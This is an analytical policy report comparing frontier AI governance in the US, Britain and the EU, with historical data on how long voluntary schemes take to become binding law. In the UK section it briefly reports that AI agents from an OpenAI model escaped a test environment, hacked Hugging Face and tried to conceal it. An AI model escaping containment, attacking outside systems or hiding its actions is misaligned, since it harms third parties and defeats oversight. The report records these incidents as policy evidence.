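### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws. This avoids one of the disputes that sank the federal privacy bills, but gives companies less reason to support the AI proposals.

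| Proposal | Main sponsor | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards, even after revision |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer so far | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

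All three would replace the voluntary schemes and go well beyond them, because neither the 2023 commitments nor the Joint Commitment lets anyone outside a company stop a release. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even with a quick vote in 2027, most of these federal duties would therefore not apply to frontier AI until well into 2028.

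### Whether pledges are the right tool

Supporters of pledges have a fairly good practical case, because companies know their own models far better than officials do and can change their controls without waiting for a legislature. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the pledge as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but acknowledges that it leaves other questions open. Wang and colleagues are more critical of the 2023 commitments, but agree that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and can work across countries with different laws.

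State law provides the best evidence for this view. California could require safety frameworks in 2025 because companies had already written some, and legislators could see roughly what a workable one contained. If the Joint Commitment leads to real audits, it may likewise make a future auditing law possible, since such a law would need qualified auditors and some agreement on what they should check.

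Critics reply that a pledge gives politicians something to announce and an excuse to do nothing more. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, found that the participants already disagreed about what they had signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the same words to reporters. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated the work as finished. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

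The history since 2023 partly supports the critics. The first commitments included outside testing of models. Three years later, five of the same companies promised outside assessment again, then took another two months to agree on a date for hiring an assessor. The companies could have built a system of independent audits in those years, but apparently they had not built one that satisfied even an administration opposed to regulation.

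A pledge can delay a statute only if the statute might otherwise have passed. In September 2026 the president opposed a statute and Congress could not agree on its contents, so the Joint Commitment probably did little to delay one then. It could do more to delay one later, because it refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations, and a Congress with the votes to act might be told that the companies' own audits have solved the problem. Members could test that claim only if someone outside the companies can see the audit results.

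## Frontier AI in Britain and the European Union

In June 2024 Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful AI models. The European Union had adopted such rules the month before. By December 2026 the EU could fine a company that broke its rules or make it withdraw a model, while Britain still needed companies' agreement to test their models before release.

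### Five principles for existing regulators

Britain's voluntary phase began on 29 March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a White Paper, *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
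- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

The principles had no legal force, but ministers expected to place regulators under a statutory duty to have due regard to them after a trial period, when Parliament had time. The duty would have been mild, since a regulator could consider a principle and still do nothing. No government has introduced it. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, tried to put the principles into law with his own bill. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament closed for the general election.

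Because Britain relied on existing regulators, a financial regulator could examine how a bank used a chatbot, but no regulator was responsible for the underlying model. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* and found that no single body coordinated it. The committee also said that developers could too easily pass liability on to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm.

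In February 2024, responding to comments on the White Paper, the government accepted that all countries would eventually have to legislate on AI, once they understood the risks better. But it would consider binding rules for the most capable models only if existing safeguards had become inadequate, existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and it doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. It would also need to find targeted measures and be satisfied that they would not unduly hold back innovation and competition.

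### Access by agreement

The most important voluntary measure was government access to new models. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test frontier models before release. Britain had just founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), to run these tests. The agreement was a statement by the summit's chair, and it did not specify how much access companies would give or how early.

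People soon disagreed about whether companies were honouring the summit agreement. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the MPs considered this a breach of the agreement and asked the next government to name the developers that had refused. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. Access did improve, and by the end of 2024 the institute had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

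Britain's access to unreleased models was still insecure two years later. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to them. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is an achievement for a scheme with no legal force, but a regulator with a right of access would not have needed the talks.

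Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level.

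This was more precise than the White House commitments of 2023, but companies chose their own thresholds and nobody had the power to check them. In 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks among the twenty that had signed by then. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a detailed safety report. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. The companies had promised transparency, but the text set no deadline for such a report, so neither side could prove its case.

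The Seoul commitments later became firmer rules outside Britain. California required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's code for AI models contains a similar provision. Britain, which had helped write the commitments, left them voluntary.

### The bill that never reached Parliament

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won the election in July, and the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the promise in softer terms. Officials drafted a short bill that would have required companies to give the institute their models for testing.

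Ministers never introduced the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. That June they talked of a broader bill instead, which would also cover the use of copyrighted work to train models. This tied a fairly narrow safety measure to a bitter dispute over copyright. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the government had still not introduced legislation on AI safety or used its new power to regulate illegal AI-generated content.

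### New principles after the incidents of 2026

AI agents hacked outside systems in 2026, which renewed attention to the subject. Rough reports that in one case, agents from an OpenAI model escaped a test environment, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done.

The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, made AI a priority for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. But Narayan told a fringe event at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a lawyer cited by Breese, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright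 law also doesn't stop companies from training models in America and selling them in Britain.

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or stop a release. The committee praised the institute but noted that it is not a regulator. Companies' cooperation did not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute thought a model was more dangerous than its developer did. The committee recommended targeted laws alongside a general duty on developers to prevent harm, which resembles the original plan for online safety.

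Burnham responded on 30 November by reading MPs part of a letter from the institute and then proposing four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it. Burnham said some of the developers had told him that intervention was needed.

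Four days later King Charles hosted the launch of ten more, the Dumfries House Principles. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped to develop them in confidential discussions. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says these discussions began with a meeting in September. Under the principles, humans should stay responsible for the most consequential decisions and AI's benefits should be shared fairly. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They come from a private foundation, no one enforces them, and they are little more precise than the five principles of 2023.

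On 19 October the government tabled a measure that might go further, an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. The opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reads it much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect and test the models of any AI company whose products an essential service relies on. Even on that reading, ministers would have to consult industry and write regulations before companies had any obligations.

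### The business secretary's objection

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a frontier AI law. According to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026), he argued that no single country could pass such a law, and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried. He also opposed a legal requirement to test models before release. The head of MI6 had just called for such tests to become the norm.

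Reynolds has a reasonable point about bargaining power. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and Britain is a much smaller market than the EU. Losing early access would also hurt Britain's defences, since the institute's tests show officials what attackers may soon be able to do. Some small websites did leave Britain because of the Online Safety Act.

A country may still be able to regulate frontier AI alone. California did so as a single state, although many developers are based there and would find it harder to leave than to leave Britain. Facebook threatened to pull its investment out of Britain in 2018, but stayed after Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

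The best figures on access come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith cites. Developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes. If the AI Act explained the whole difference between the two figures, it would have affected about one release in 25, but the EU's other technology laws probably explain some of it. Neither Britain nor the EU requires testing before release, so these figures do not show how companies would react to such a rule. They do suggest that a general loss of access is unlikely, and the objection about access hardly applies to milder duties such as reporting incidents.

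### Why the promise was not enough

The conditions of February 2024 help to show where the British promise got stuck.

| Condition for binding rules | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing safeguards are inadequate | Probably met: agents had escaped from tests, and the institute warned that control could fall behind |
| Doubt that all relevant companies will carry out voluntary measures effectively | Met: some had refused access or published no framework, and Narayan said Britain could not "rely solely" on developers |
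| Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risks | Mostly met: no body could demand a model for safety testing |
| Ministers have found targeted measures | Available, in the 2024 draft bill, the committee's report and foreign laws, but ministers had not adopted any |
| Measures would not unduly hold back innovation and competition | Disputed: this is close to Reynolds's objection |

Nobody can prove the last condition in advance, so a government that wants to wait can always cite it. The list included no review date and no outside body to judge whether the conditions had been met. The Conservative list did not bind Labour, which had promised regulation without conditions in its manifesto, but in office Labour returned to much the same worry about costs.

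The voluntary scheme has also become a reason not to legislate. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. The better the voluntary access works, the more Britain has to lose by asking for a legal right to it, and this can influence ministers even if companies make no threats.

In the 1980s, the risk of losing European business pushed British ministers into a data protection law. Today no country restricts trade with Britain for lacking a frontier AI law, and British developers can follow the EU's rules when they sell there. The strongest outside pressure now comes from the US government, which wants less regulation.

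In the October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said that protecting people also takes institutions with the expertise to act. He recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed inspectors. This is a good argument for funding AISI. But the 1833 act let inspectors enter a mill without its owner's permission, and AISI has no comparable power.

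### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of general-purpose models. The proposal regulated AI by its use. It banned a few uses, put strict rules on high-risk ones such as choosing job applicants, and left most others alone. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they can do many kinds of task and so have no fixed use.

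Member states had already begun to discuss the problem when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Parliament wrote specific duties for the developers of such models into its June 2023 version of the Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. They worried about burdening European developers such as France's Mistral. The December compromise put short, binding duties in the Act and left the details to a code.

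All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, help businesses that build on their models understand them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models that carry what the Act calls systemic risk must also test those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

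The EU adopted the Act in May 2024, less than seven months after the G7 agreed its voluntary code. It moved this fast because a bill was already passing through its institutions when the new models appeared. If the EU had proposed a separate law on frontier models in 2023, adoption would probably have taken years longer. British ministers had also used an existing bill in 1974, when they added rules on credit files to consumer credit legislation.

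### The Code of Practice

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. During that year, companies could use a code as guidance. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants. They missed their May deadline and published the code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

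Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

The Act imposes the same duties on companies that sign the code and on those, like Meta, that don't. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, and the Commission mainly checks whether the company has kept to it. A company that hasn't signed must show that its own methods are adequate and should expect more questions. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but following the code doesn't give a company immunity.

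The AI code is a form of co-regulation, like the EU's disinformation code, but it was backed by a statute from the beginning. It makes the Act's vague requirements more precise. For example, the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, while the code gives them two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Like the Seoul commitments, the code still lets each company define the level of risk it will accept.

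### The first test of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and make companies restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

After the hacking incidents, the Commission reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

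The AI companies may have a defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests from which the agents escaped. But it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could reply that the exemption ended once an agent was attacking real companies. The AI companies could answer that nobody intended a real-world test. If they win, the EU's rules will be weakest where the 2026 incidents happened, inside the laboratory before release. The British committee named internal use and containment as a gap for the same reason.

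### Rules that waited for standards

The Act's rules on high-risk uses have been delayed. They were due to apply from August 2026. The rules rely on technical standards that set out how to test, for example, hiring software for bias. In 2023 the Commission asked European standards bodies to finish these standards by spring 2025, but they missed the date. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the member states and Parliament agreed to one in 2026. The rules will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. The commencement lag for the first group will be about three and a half years.

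Critics of early legislation can fairly say that the EU passed a law before anyone knew how to comply with it. British officials avoided this with connected devices by helping to write a technical standard two years before Parliament acted. Missing standards contributed to the EU's delay, but so did European companies' lobbying for a pause and the Commission's growing concern about the EU's competitiveness. Without the law, the standards bodies would also have had little reason to write the standards.

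General-purpose models had no finished standards either, but the EU did not postpone the main duties on their providers. The Act let providers use a code of practice until standards were ready, and a small group of experts could write a code faster than a standards body could reach consensus. Legislating before standards exist therefore seems workable if the law provides another source of detail, but risky if the duties have to wait for the standards.

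### What each side can compel

The ten gaps that the British committee identified are a useful checklist for comparing the two systems.

| Gap | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of unacceptable risk | None in law | Companies set their own limits under the code |
| Access to models | By agreement | The Commission can demand it for models on the market |
| Independent verification | Voluntary | The code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
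| Internal use, training and containment | No specific rules | Disputed, because of the research exemption |
| Safety evidence before release | Voluntary | Signatories send the Commission a report by the time of release |
| Incident reporting | No general duty on AI developers | Compulsory for models with systemic risk |
| Power to stop a model | No specific power | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |
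| Irreversible release of model weights | No specific rules | No ban, but the safety duties apply if the model carries systemic risk |
| Liability | General law | Mostly general law; a planned AI liability directive was withdrawn |
| Whistleblowers | General employment law | EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the Act since August 2026 |

The EU has binding rules on most of these points, but its powers are strongest after a model is on sale. AISI often sees models earlier, so British officials may sometimes know more about a new model than the Commission does. If they found something alarming, they could warn the developer and the public. The Commission could order the developer to act, though it has not yet done so. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU rules.

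## Triggers and delays across the cases

The EU adopted binding rules for general-purpose AI less than seven months after the G7 agreed a voluntary code. American laboratories that pay for their own genetic engineering have gone more than 51 years without a general binding rule. The other cases fall between these two. The table lists the cases from shortest lag to longest, and a plus sign marks a case with no binding rule yet.

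| Case | Voluntary phase began | First binding rule | Lag (years) | Commencement lag | Trigger | Voluntary text that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI, EU | Oct 2023 | May 2024 | 0.6 | 14 months; 26 until enforceable | ChatGPT's release while a bill was pending | Some, in a new code under the Act |
| Children's websites, US | July 1997 | Oct 1998 | 1.3 | 18 months | Survey of websites | Some; approved industry guidelines count as compliance |
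| Frontier AI, US federal | July 2023 | None | 3.4+ | | | |
| Genetic engineering, Britain | Early 1975 | Aug 1978 | 3.5 | Short | Advice from official committees | Little; containment standards stayed advisory |
| Frontier AI, Britain | Mar 2023 | None | 3.7+ | | | |
| Disinformation, EU | Oct 2018 | Oct 2022 | 4.0 | 10 months for the largest platforms | Review of the code | Most, in a longer code with legal weight |
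| Connected devices, Britain | Oct 2018 | Dec 2022 | 4.2 | 17 months | Planned follow-up to the code | 3 of 13 guidelines |
| Pipelines, US | 2011 | May 2021 | 10 | Days to weeks | Colonial attack | Some, as a checklist |
| Data protection, Britain | July 1972 | July 1984 | 12 | 40 months for all duties | Foreign law and trade | Most |
| Synthetic DNA orders, US | Oct 2010 | None | 15+ | | | |
| Derivatives, US | Mar 1995 | July 2010 | 15.4 | 32 months for clearing | Financial crisis | Little |
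| Social networks, Britain | Apr 2008 | Oct 2023 | 15.5 | 17 months | Companies missing from talks | Little |
| General websites, US federal | July 1997 | None | 28+ | | | |
| Privately funded genetic engineering, US | Feb 1975 | None | 51+ | | | |

The unfinished waits for synthetic DNA and general websites are measured to the end of 2025, and the other unfinished waits to December 2026. The table omits California's frontier AI law because it followed a federal scheme rather than one of the state's own. It also omits four narrower or overlapping laws: Britain's rules on credit files (a wait of 2 years), the EU's derivatives regulation (about 3.5), the European Community's directives on genetic engineering (about 8, counted from its 1982 recommendation) and American rules on engineered products (12).

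Four of the five open waits are American. This is consistent with how many people in Washington can block a bill, but the table has only two EU cases, and both are there partly because the EU acted.

The delay between a law's passage and its taking effect has no obvious relation to the earlier delays. Parts of a law can also take effect at different times, which a single figure doesn't show. Under Britain's 1984 Act, organisations could apply to register from November 1985, according to Hansard (1985), but people could not demand to see their own files until November 1987.

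### Six possible triggers

A disaster came just before the binding rule in only two of the nine cases where voluntary governance became binding, American derivatives and pipelines. Both had been governed voluntarily for at least ten years, so a disaster may lead to a binding rule when nothing else has. But many disasters don't. Two years after Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, Congress removed regulators' power over most swaps. After AI agents hacked outside companies in 2026, the White House responded with a pledge. The tragedies that people often credit for Britain's Online Safety Act became national news only after ministers had promised to legislate.

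British data protection is the one clear case where foreign law and trade triggered a statute. Warren and Dearnley (2005) examined unpublished memoranda and letters from the period and concluded that foreign legislation and Britain's place in international data flows pushed a reluctant government to legislate. They give some credit to former members of Lindop's committee, who kept pressing ministers to keep their report from being forgotten. The government cited privacy as well as trade. CIPIL's *Data Protection Laws and Freedom of Expression*, a survey by a Cambridge law centre, notes that the 1982 White Paper gave two reasons for a law, the first being the threat to privacy from fast-growing computer use.

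The American cases are evidence against trade as a general explanation for why voluntary governance becomes binding law. European law put pressure on American websites in the 1990s and on investment banks in 2004, and each time American officials met the European requirements with a voluntary scheme. Foreign pressure seems to produce a statute only when no weaker measure would meet the foreign requirements.

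Evidence that companies weren't taking part, or were doing too little, has a better record of prompting legislation, at least in Europe. British ministers promised a law after ten of 14 companies missed their talks, and the European Commission moved towards one after finding that platforms applied the disinformation code unevenly. In the United States, a survey of children's websites led to a statute within five months. But a similar survey of general websites in 2000 did not lead to one, and neither auditors' findings about pipelines in 2018 nor the influenza test of DNA suppliers produced a binding rule. British ministers and the European Commission can respond to poor results by introducing a bill themselves, but the Federal Trade Commission had to persuade Congress, which found it easier to agree on rules for children's websites.

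Planned review can lead to binding rules, but a promise of review achieves little unless somebody is responsible for carrying it out. Review worked for British connected devices, where officials proposed compulsory rules seven months after publishing the code. Britain's genetic engineering rule also came from a series of official committees rather than in response to an accident. Most of the counterexamples are plans that nobody carried out. No government set up the commission that Younger wanted to watch over computers, and Britain's 2024 conditions for AI legislation had no review date.

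Local and state governments often act first, but in these cases their laws never led to a national one. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines binding in 1977, but Congress did not pass a law. Many states now have privacy laws, and disagreement over whether a federal statute should override them is helping to block one. State laws do spread to other states, as California's frontier AI law did to New York and Illinois, and companies may follow them nationwide.

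Industry sometimes asks for a single rule. In 1977 American scientists wanted uniform national standards for recombinant DNA, then turned against the Senate bill when they saw its penalties. Many technology companies now want a federal privacy law, usually on condition that it overrides state laws. The derivatives dealers wanted legal certainty, and a 2000 statute provided it without giving them new duties. British data protection is again the best supporting case. Hansard (1982) records an MP telling the Commons that a director of Lucas Industries, a manufacturer, wanted urgent legislation so that British companies could keep sending data abroad. But the companies wanted a law because of foreign rules, so their request is hard to count as a separate trigger.

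### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain in 1984 why a problem can lead to a law in one year and to nothing in another. His account has three parts, which he called streams because each develops largely on its own. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes them roughly as follows.

- Problems: policymakers attend to a small fraction of the problems they could address. An accident can pull their attention to a new one, but it soon moves on.
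- Proposals: officials, academics and interest groups work on solutions for years, often before anyone in power has asked. They revise each idea until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists.
- Politics: elections, the national mood and organised interests affect whether people in power have a motive to act.

Major change becomes possible when all three come together, which Kingdon called a window of opportunity. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Writing a good proposal takes longer than public attention lasts, so the proposal usually has to exist before the event that makes people want it.

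Thomas Birkland studied triggering events, which political scientists call focusing events. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises his finding that such events don't automatically open a policy window. An event has more effect when the public already cares about the subject, the cause and harm are clear, and organised groups are ready to use it.

This helps explain why some disasters produced no binding rule. After the Colonial attack, anyone queueing for petrol could see the harm and its cause, but when the hedge fund failed in 1998, private creditors paid and most people lost nothing. The AI incidents of 2026 are closer to the hedge fund's failure, since the known victims were mainly companies. Public worry about AI may also influence Congress less than polls suggest. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that social media discussion of AI's economic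 effects influenced what members of Congress attended to, but discussion of its ethics did not.

Later scholars split Kingdon's policy window in two, which fits the British cases well. Signé describes work by Herweg and colleagues that separates getting a proposal onto the agenda from getting it adopted, and a revision by Øvald in which the first step produces only a commitment. British ministers committed to act on online safety in May 2018, but their proposal took more than five years to be adopted. Labour made a commitment on frontier AI in 2024 and has not yet completed the adoption step.

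Kingdon's account can fit nearly anything, which is its weakness. British data protection had a proposal from 1969 and a political motive from about 1980, but little evidence of harm to privacy. The theory still fits if lost trade was the problem, but then almost any motive for a law could count as a problem. Cairney and Zahariadis accept that this flexibility may have drawbacks, and discuss how to turn the metaphor into something researchers can test. Connected devices are also a difficult case for the theory, since officials proposed compulsory rules in 2019 without any sudden rise in public attention. The theory seems most useful for contested laws, and less useful for modest ones that a ministry can prepare quietly.

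### The drug law of 1938

A case outside the set is a somewhat fairer test. In 1938 the United States replaced its 1906 food and drug law, a well-known example of legislation after a disaster. The 1906 law was already binding, so the case has no voluntary phase to measure.

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for safety. The law did not require safety tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which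 implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

Congress already had a bill, and Cavers, an adviser who had helped draft it, describes its progress in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the first version in June 1933. Each chamber had passed a version by 1936, but they could not agree on whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, and the House had not acted on it when the deaths began. President Roosevelt signed the final act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after doctors first reported the deaths.

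The speed of legislation supports Kingdon's view that a proposal needs to be ready when a crisis creates an opening. Ballentine notes that in 1962 Congress passed a drug bill that was already pending after thalidomide caused birth defects abroad. No comparably complete bill was pending when Lehman went bankrupt, and the Dodd-Frank Act took another 22 months.

It is less clear how much the deaths contributed. Ballentine thinks they hastened the act. Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass, but credits the deaths with adding a requirement that officials review a new drug's safety before sale. None of the earlier versions contained this requirement, and Cavers thought the poisoning might well have happened even if Congress had passed one of them. So the pending bill did not adequately address the disaster until legislators changed it. Publicity in early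 2019 may have similarly reshaped Britain's plans for social media.

Congress removed another obstacle in March 1938, when it gave the Federal Trade Commission control of drug advertising in a separate act. This settled the dispute that had killed the 1936 bill, though Cavers doesn't connect the settlement with the deaths. Even after a hundred deaths, another fight followed. Apple growers, worried about limits on pesticide residues, wanted courts to have more power to overturn the government's rules. The Agriculture Secretary thought keeping the old law would be better than accepting their clause.

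Cavers's account fits poorly with the common story, described in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), in which a tragedy energises the public and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. Newspapers and magazines mostly ignored the bill because they feared losing advertising, and consumer groups were still asking about its status five months after it became law. Cavers had worked on the bill and admits to being a biased judge, and Ballentine was writing for the FDA's own magazine, but they agree that the proposal was years old when the disaster came. The public had shown little interest beforehand, but Birkland's other two conditions were present: the harm was obvious and a laboratory had identified its cause within days, and women's organisations had been campaigning for the bill since 1933.

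### Counting the unfinished cases

The typical lag is much longer than 4.2 years, the median of the nine finished cases in the table. That median leaves out the two longest waits because they have gone on so long without ending. Treating open waits as if they had just ended would also be wrong, since Britain could pass a frontier AI law next year or in 2050.

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their usual solution, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, keeps each unfinished case in the count for as long as it is known to have lasted and then removes it. The calculation is short enough to do by hand:

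1. At each lag where a case hardened, count the cases that had stayed voluntary until then. Call this number n.
2. Work out the fraction that remained voluntary after that point, which is (n − 1)/n when one case hardens.
3. Multiply the fractions together, in order.

All 14 cases were still voluntary just before 0.6 years, when the EU acted, so the first fraction is 13/14. The next is 12/13. American frontier AI is counted only up to 3.4 years, when it was still voluntary, so 11 cases remained when the British genetic engineering rule came at 3.5 years.

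| Lag (years) | Case that hardened | Voluntary just before | Fraction remaining | Estimated share still voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | General-purpose AI, EU | 14 | 13/14 | 93% |
| 1.3 | Children's websites, US | 13 | 12/13 | 86% |
| 3.5 | Genetic engineering, Britain | 11 | 10/11 | 78% |
| 4.0 | Disinformation, EU | 9 | 8/9 | 69% |
| 4.2 | Connected devices, Britain | 8 | 7/8 | 61% |
| 10 | Pipelines, US | 7 | 6/7 | 52% |
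| 12 | Data protection, Britain | 6 | 5/6 | 43% |
| 15.4 | Derivatives, US | 4 | 3/4 | 32% |
| 15.5 | Social networks, Britain | 3 | 2/3 | 22% |

The estimated median lag is 12 years, when the share of cases still voluntary falls below half. That is nearly three times the median for only the cases that became binding law. About 39% of cases became binding within five years. The method gives no average because two cases were still voluntary at the end of the observation period, and nobody knows how long they will stay that way.

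### Moving one start date

These results depend heavily on the start date chosen for each case. For American derivatives, the table starts with the dealers' framework of March 1995. Someone more interested in how dealers processed and cleared their trades could start with the first meeting of the New York Fed's group, which Madigan's *Voluntary commitments take back seat to Dodd-Frank* dates to 15 September 2005. The lag then drops from 15.4 years to 4.8. That change lowers the median for the whole set from 12 years to 10 and raises the share of cases that became binding within five years from 39% to 48%.

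Changing the EU's start date has the opposite effect. If the lag for general-purpose AI is measured from the 2019 ethics guidelines, it grows from seven months to just over five years. The share of cases that became binding within five years then falls to 32%, while the median lag stays at 12 years. Adding the four omitted laws would lower the median to 10 years.

Even if the 14 cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from roughly 4 to 15 years. Because they were not chosen at random, they cannot show what share of voluntary schemes become binding law or how long that normally takes. The 12-year median describes only these cases and is not a forecast for frontier AI.

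### The schemes nobody writes about

The most serious bias probably comes from which schemes leave a record. A voluntary scheme that fails badly produces hearings, inquiries and lawsuits, and a scheme that becomes law produces parliamentary debates. A code that companies simply follow for 20 years is hard to find because people have little reason to write about it. Codes that everyone ignored, like South Korea's robot charter, are almost as hard to find.

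Suppose, for illustration, that researchers had overlooked ten quiet schemes, each still voluntary after 20 years. Adding them to the 14 cases would leave an estimated 59% still voluntary after 15.5 years, and the estimate would never fall below half, so there would be no median. Nobody knows whether the real number of overlooked schemes is ten or several hundred. A reasonable start would be to pick programmes at random from the Arizona State University database and follow each one, although many are strategies too vague for a legislature to turn into law.

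The list of triggers has a similar problem. Anyone who looks back from a law will find some alarming event in the year or two before it. Later accounts of the Online Safety Act, for example, cite the Christchurch attack. To test whether disasters lead to laws, a researcher would have to start with a list of disasters, including those that legislators ignored, and count how many did.

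## Whether voluntary schemes delay legislation or prepare it

Critics of voluntary schemes argue that they remove the pressure for a law, so companies can put off strict rules by adopting mild ones. Supporters argue that they give legislators tested wording, data and people who know how to check compliance. Both can be right, since a pledge can delay a statute for ten years and then supply part of its text.

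Economists have studied the question mainly in pollution control, where voluntary agreements are common and results are easier to measure than in most fields.

### What a company will pay to avoid a law

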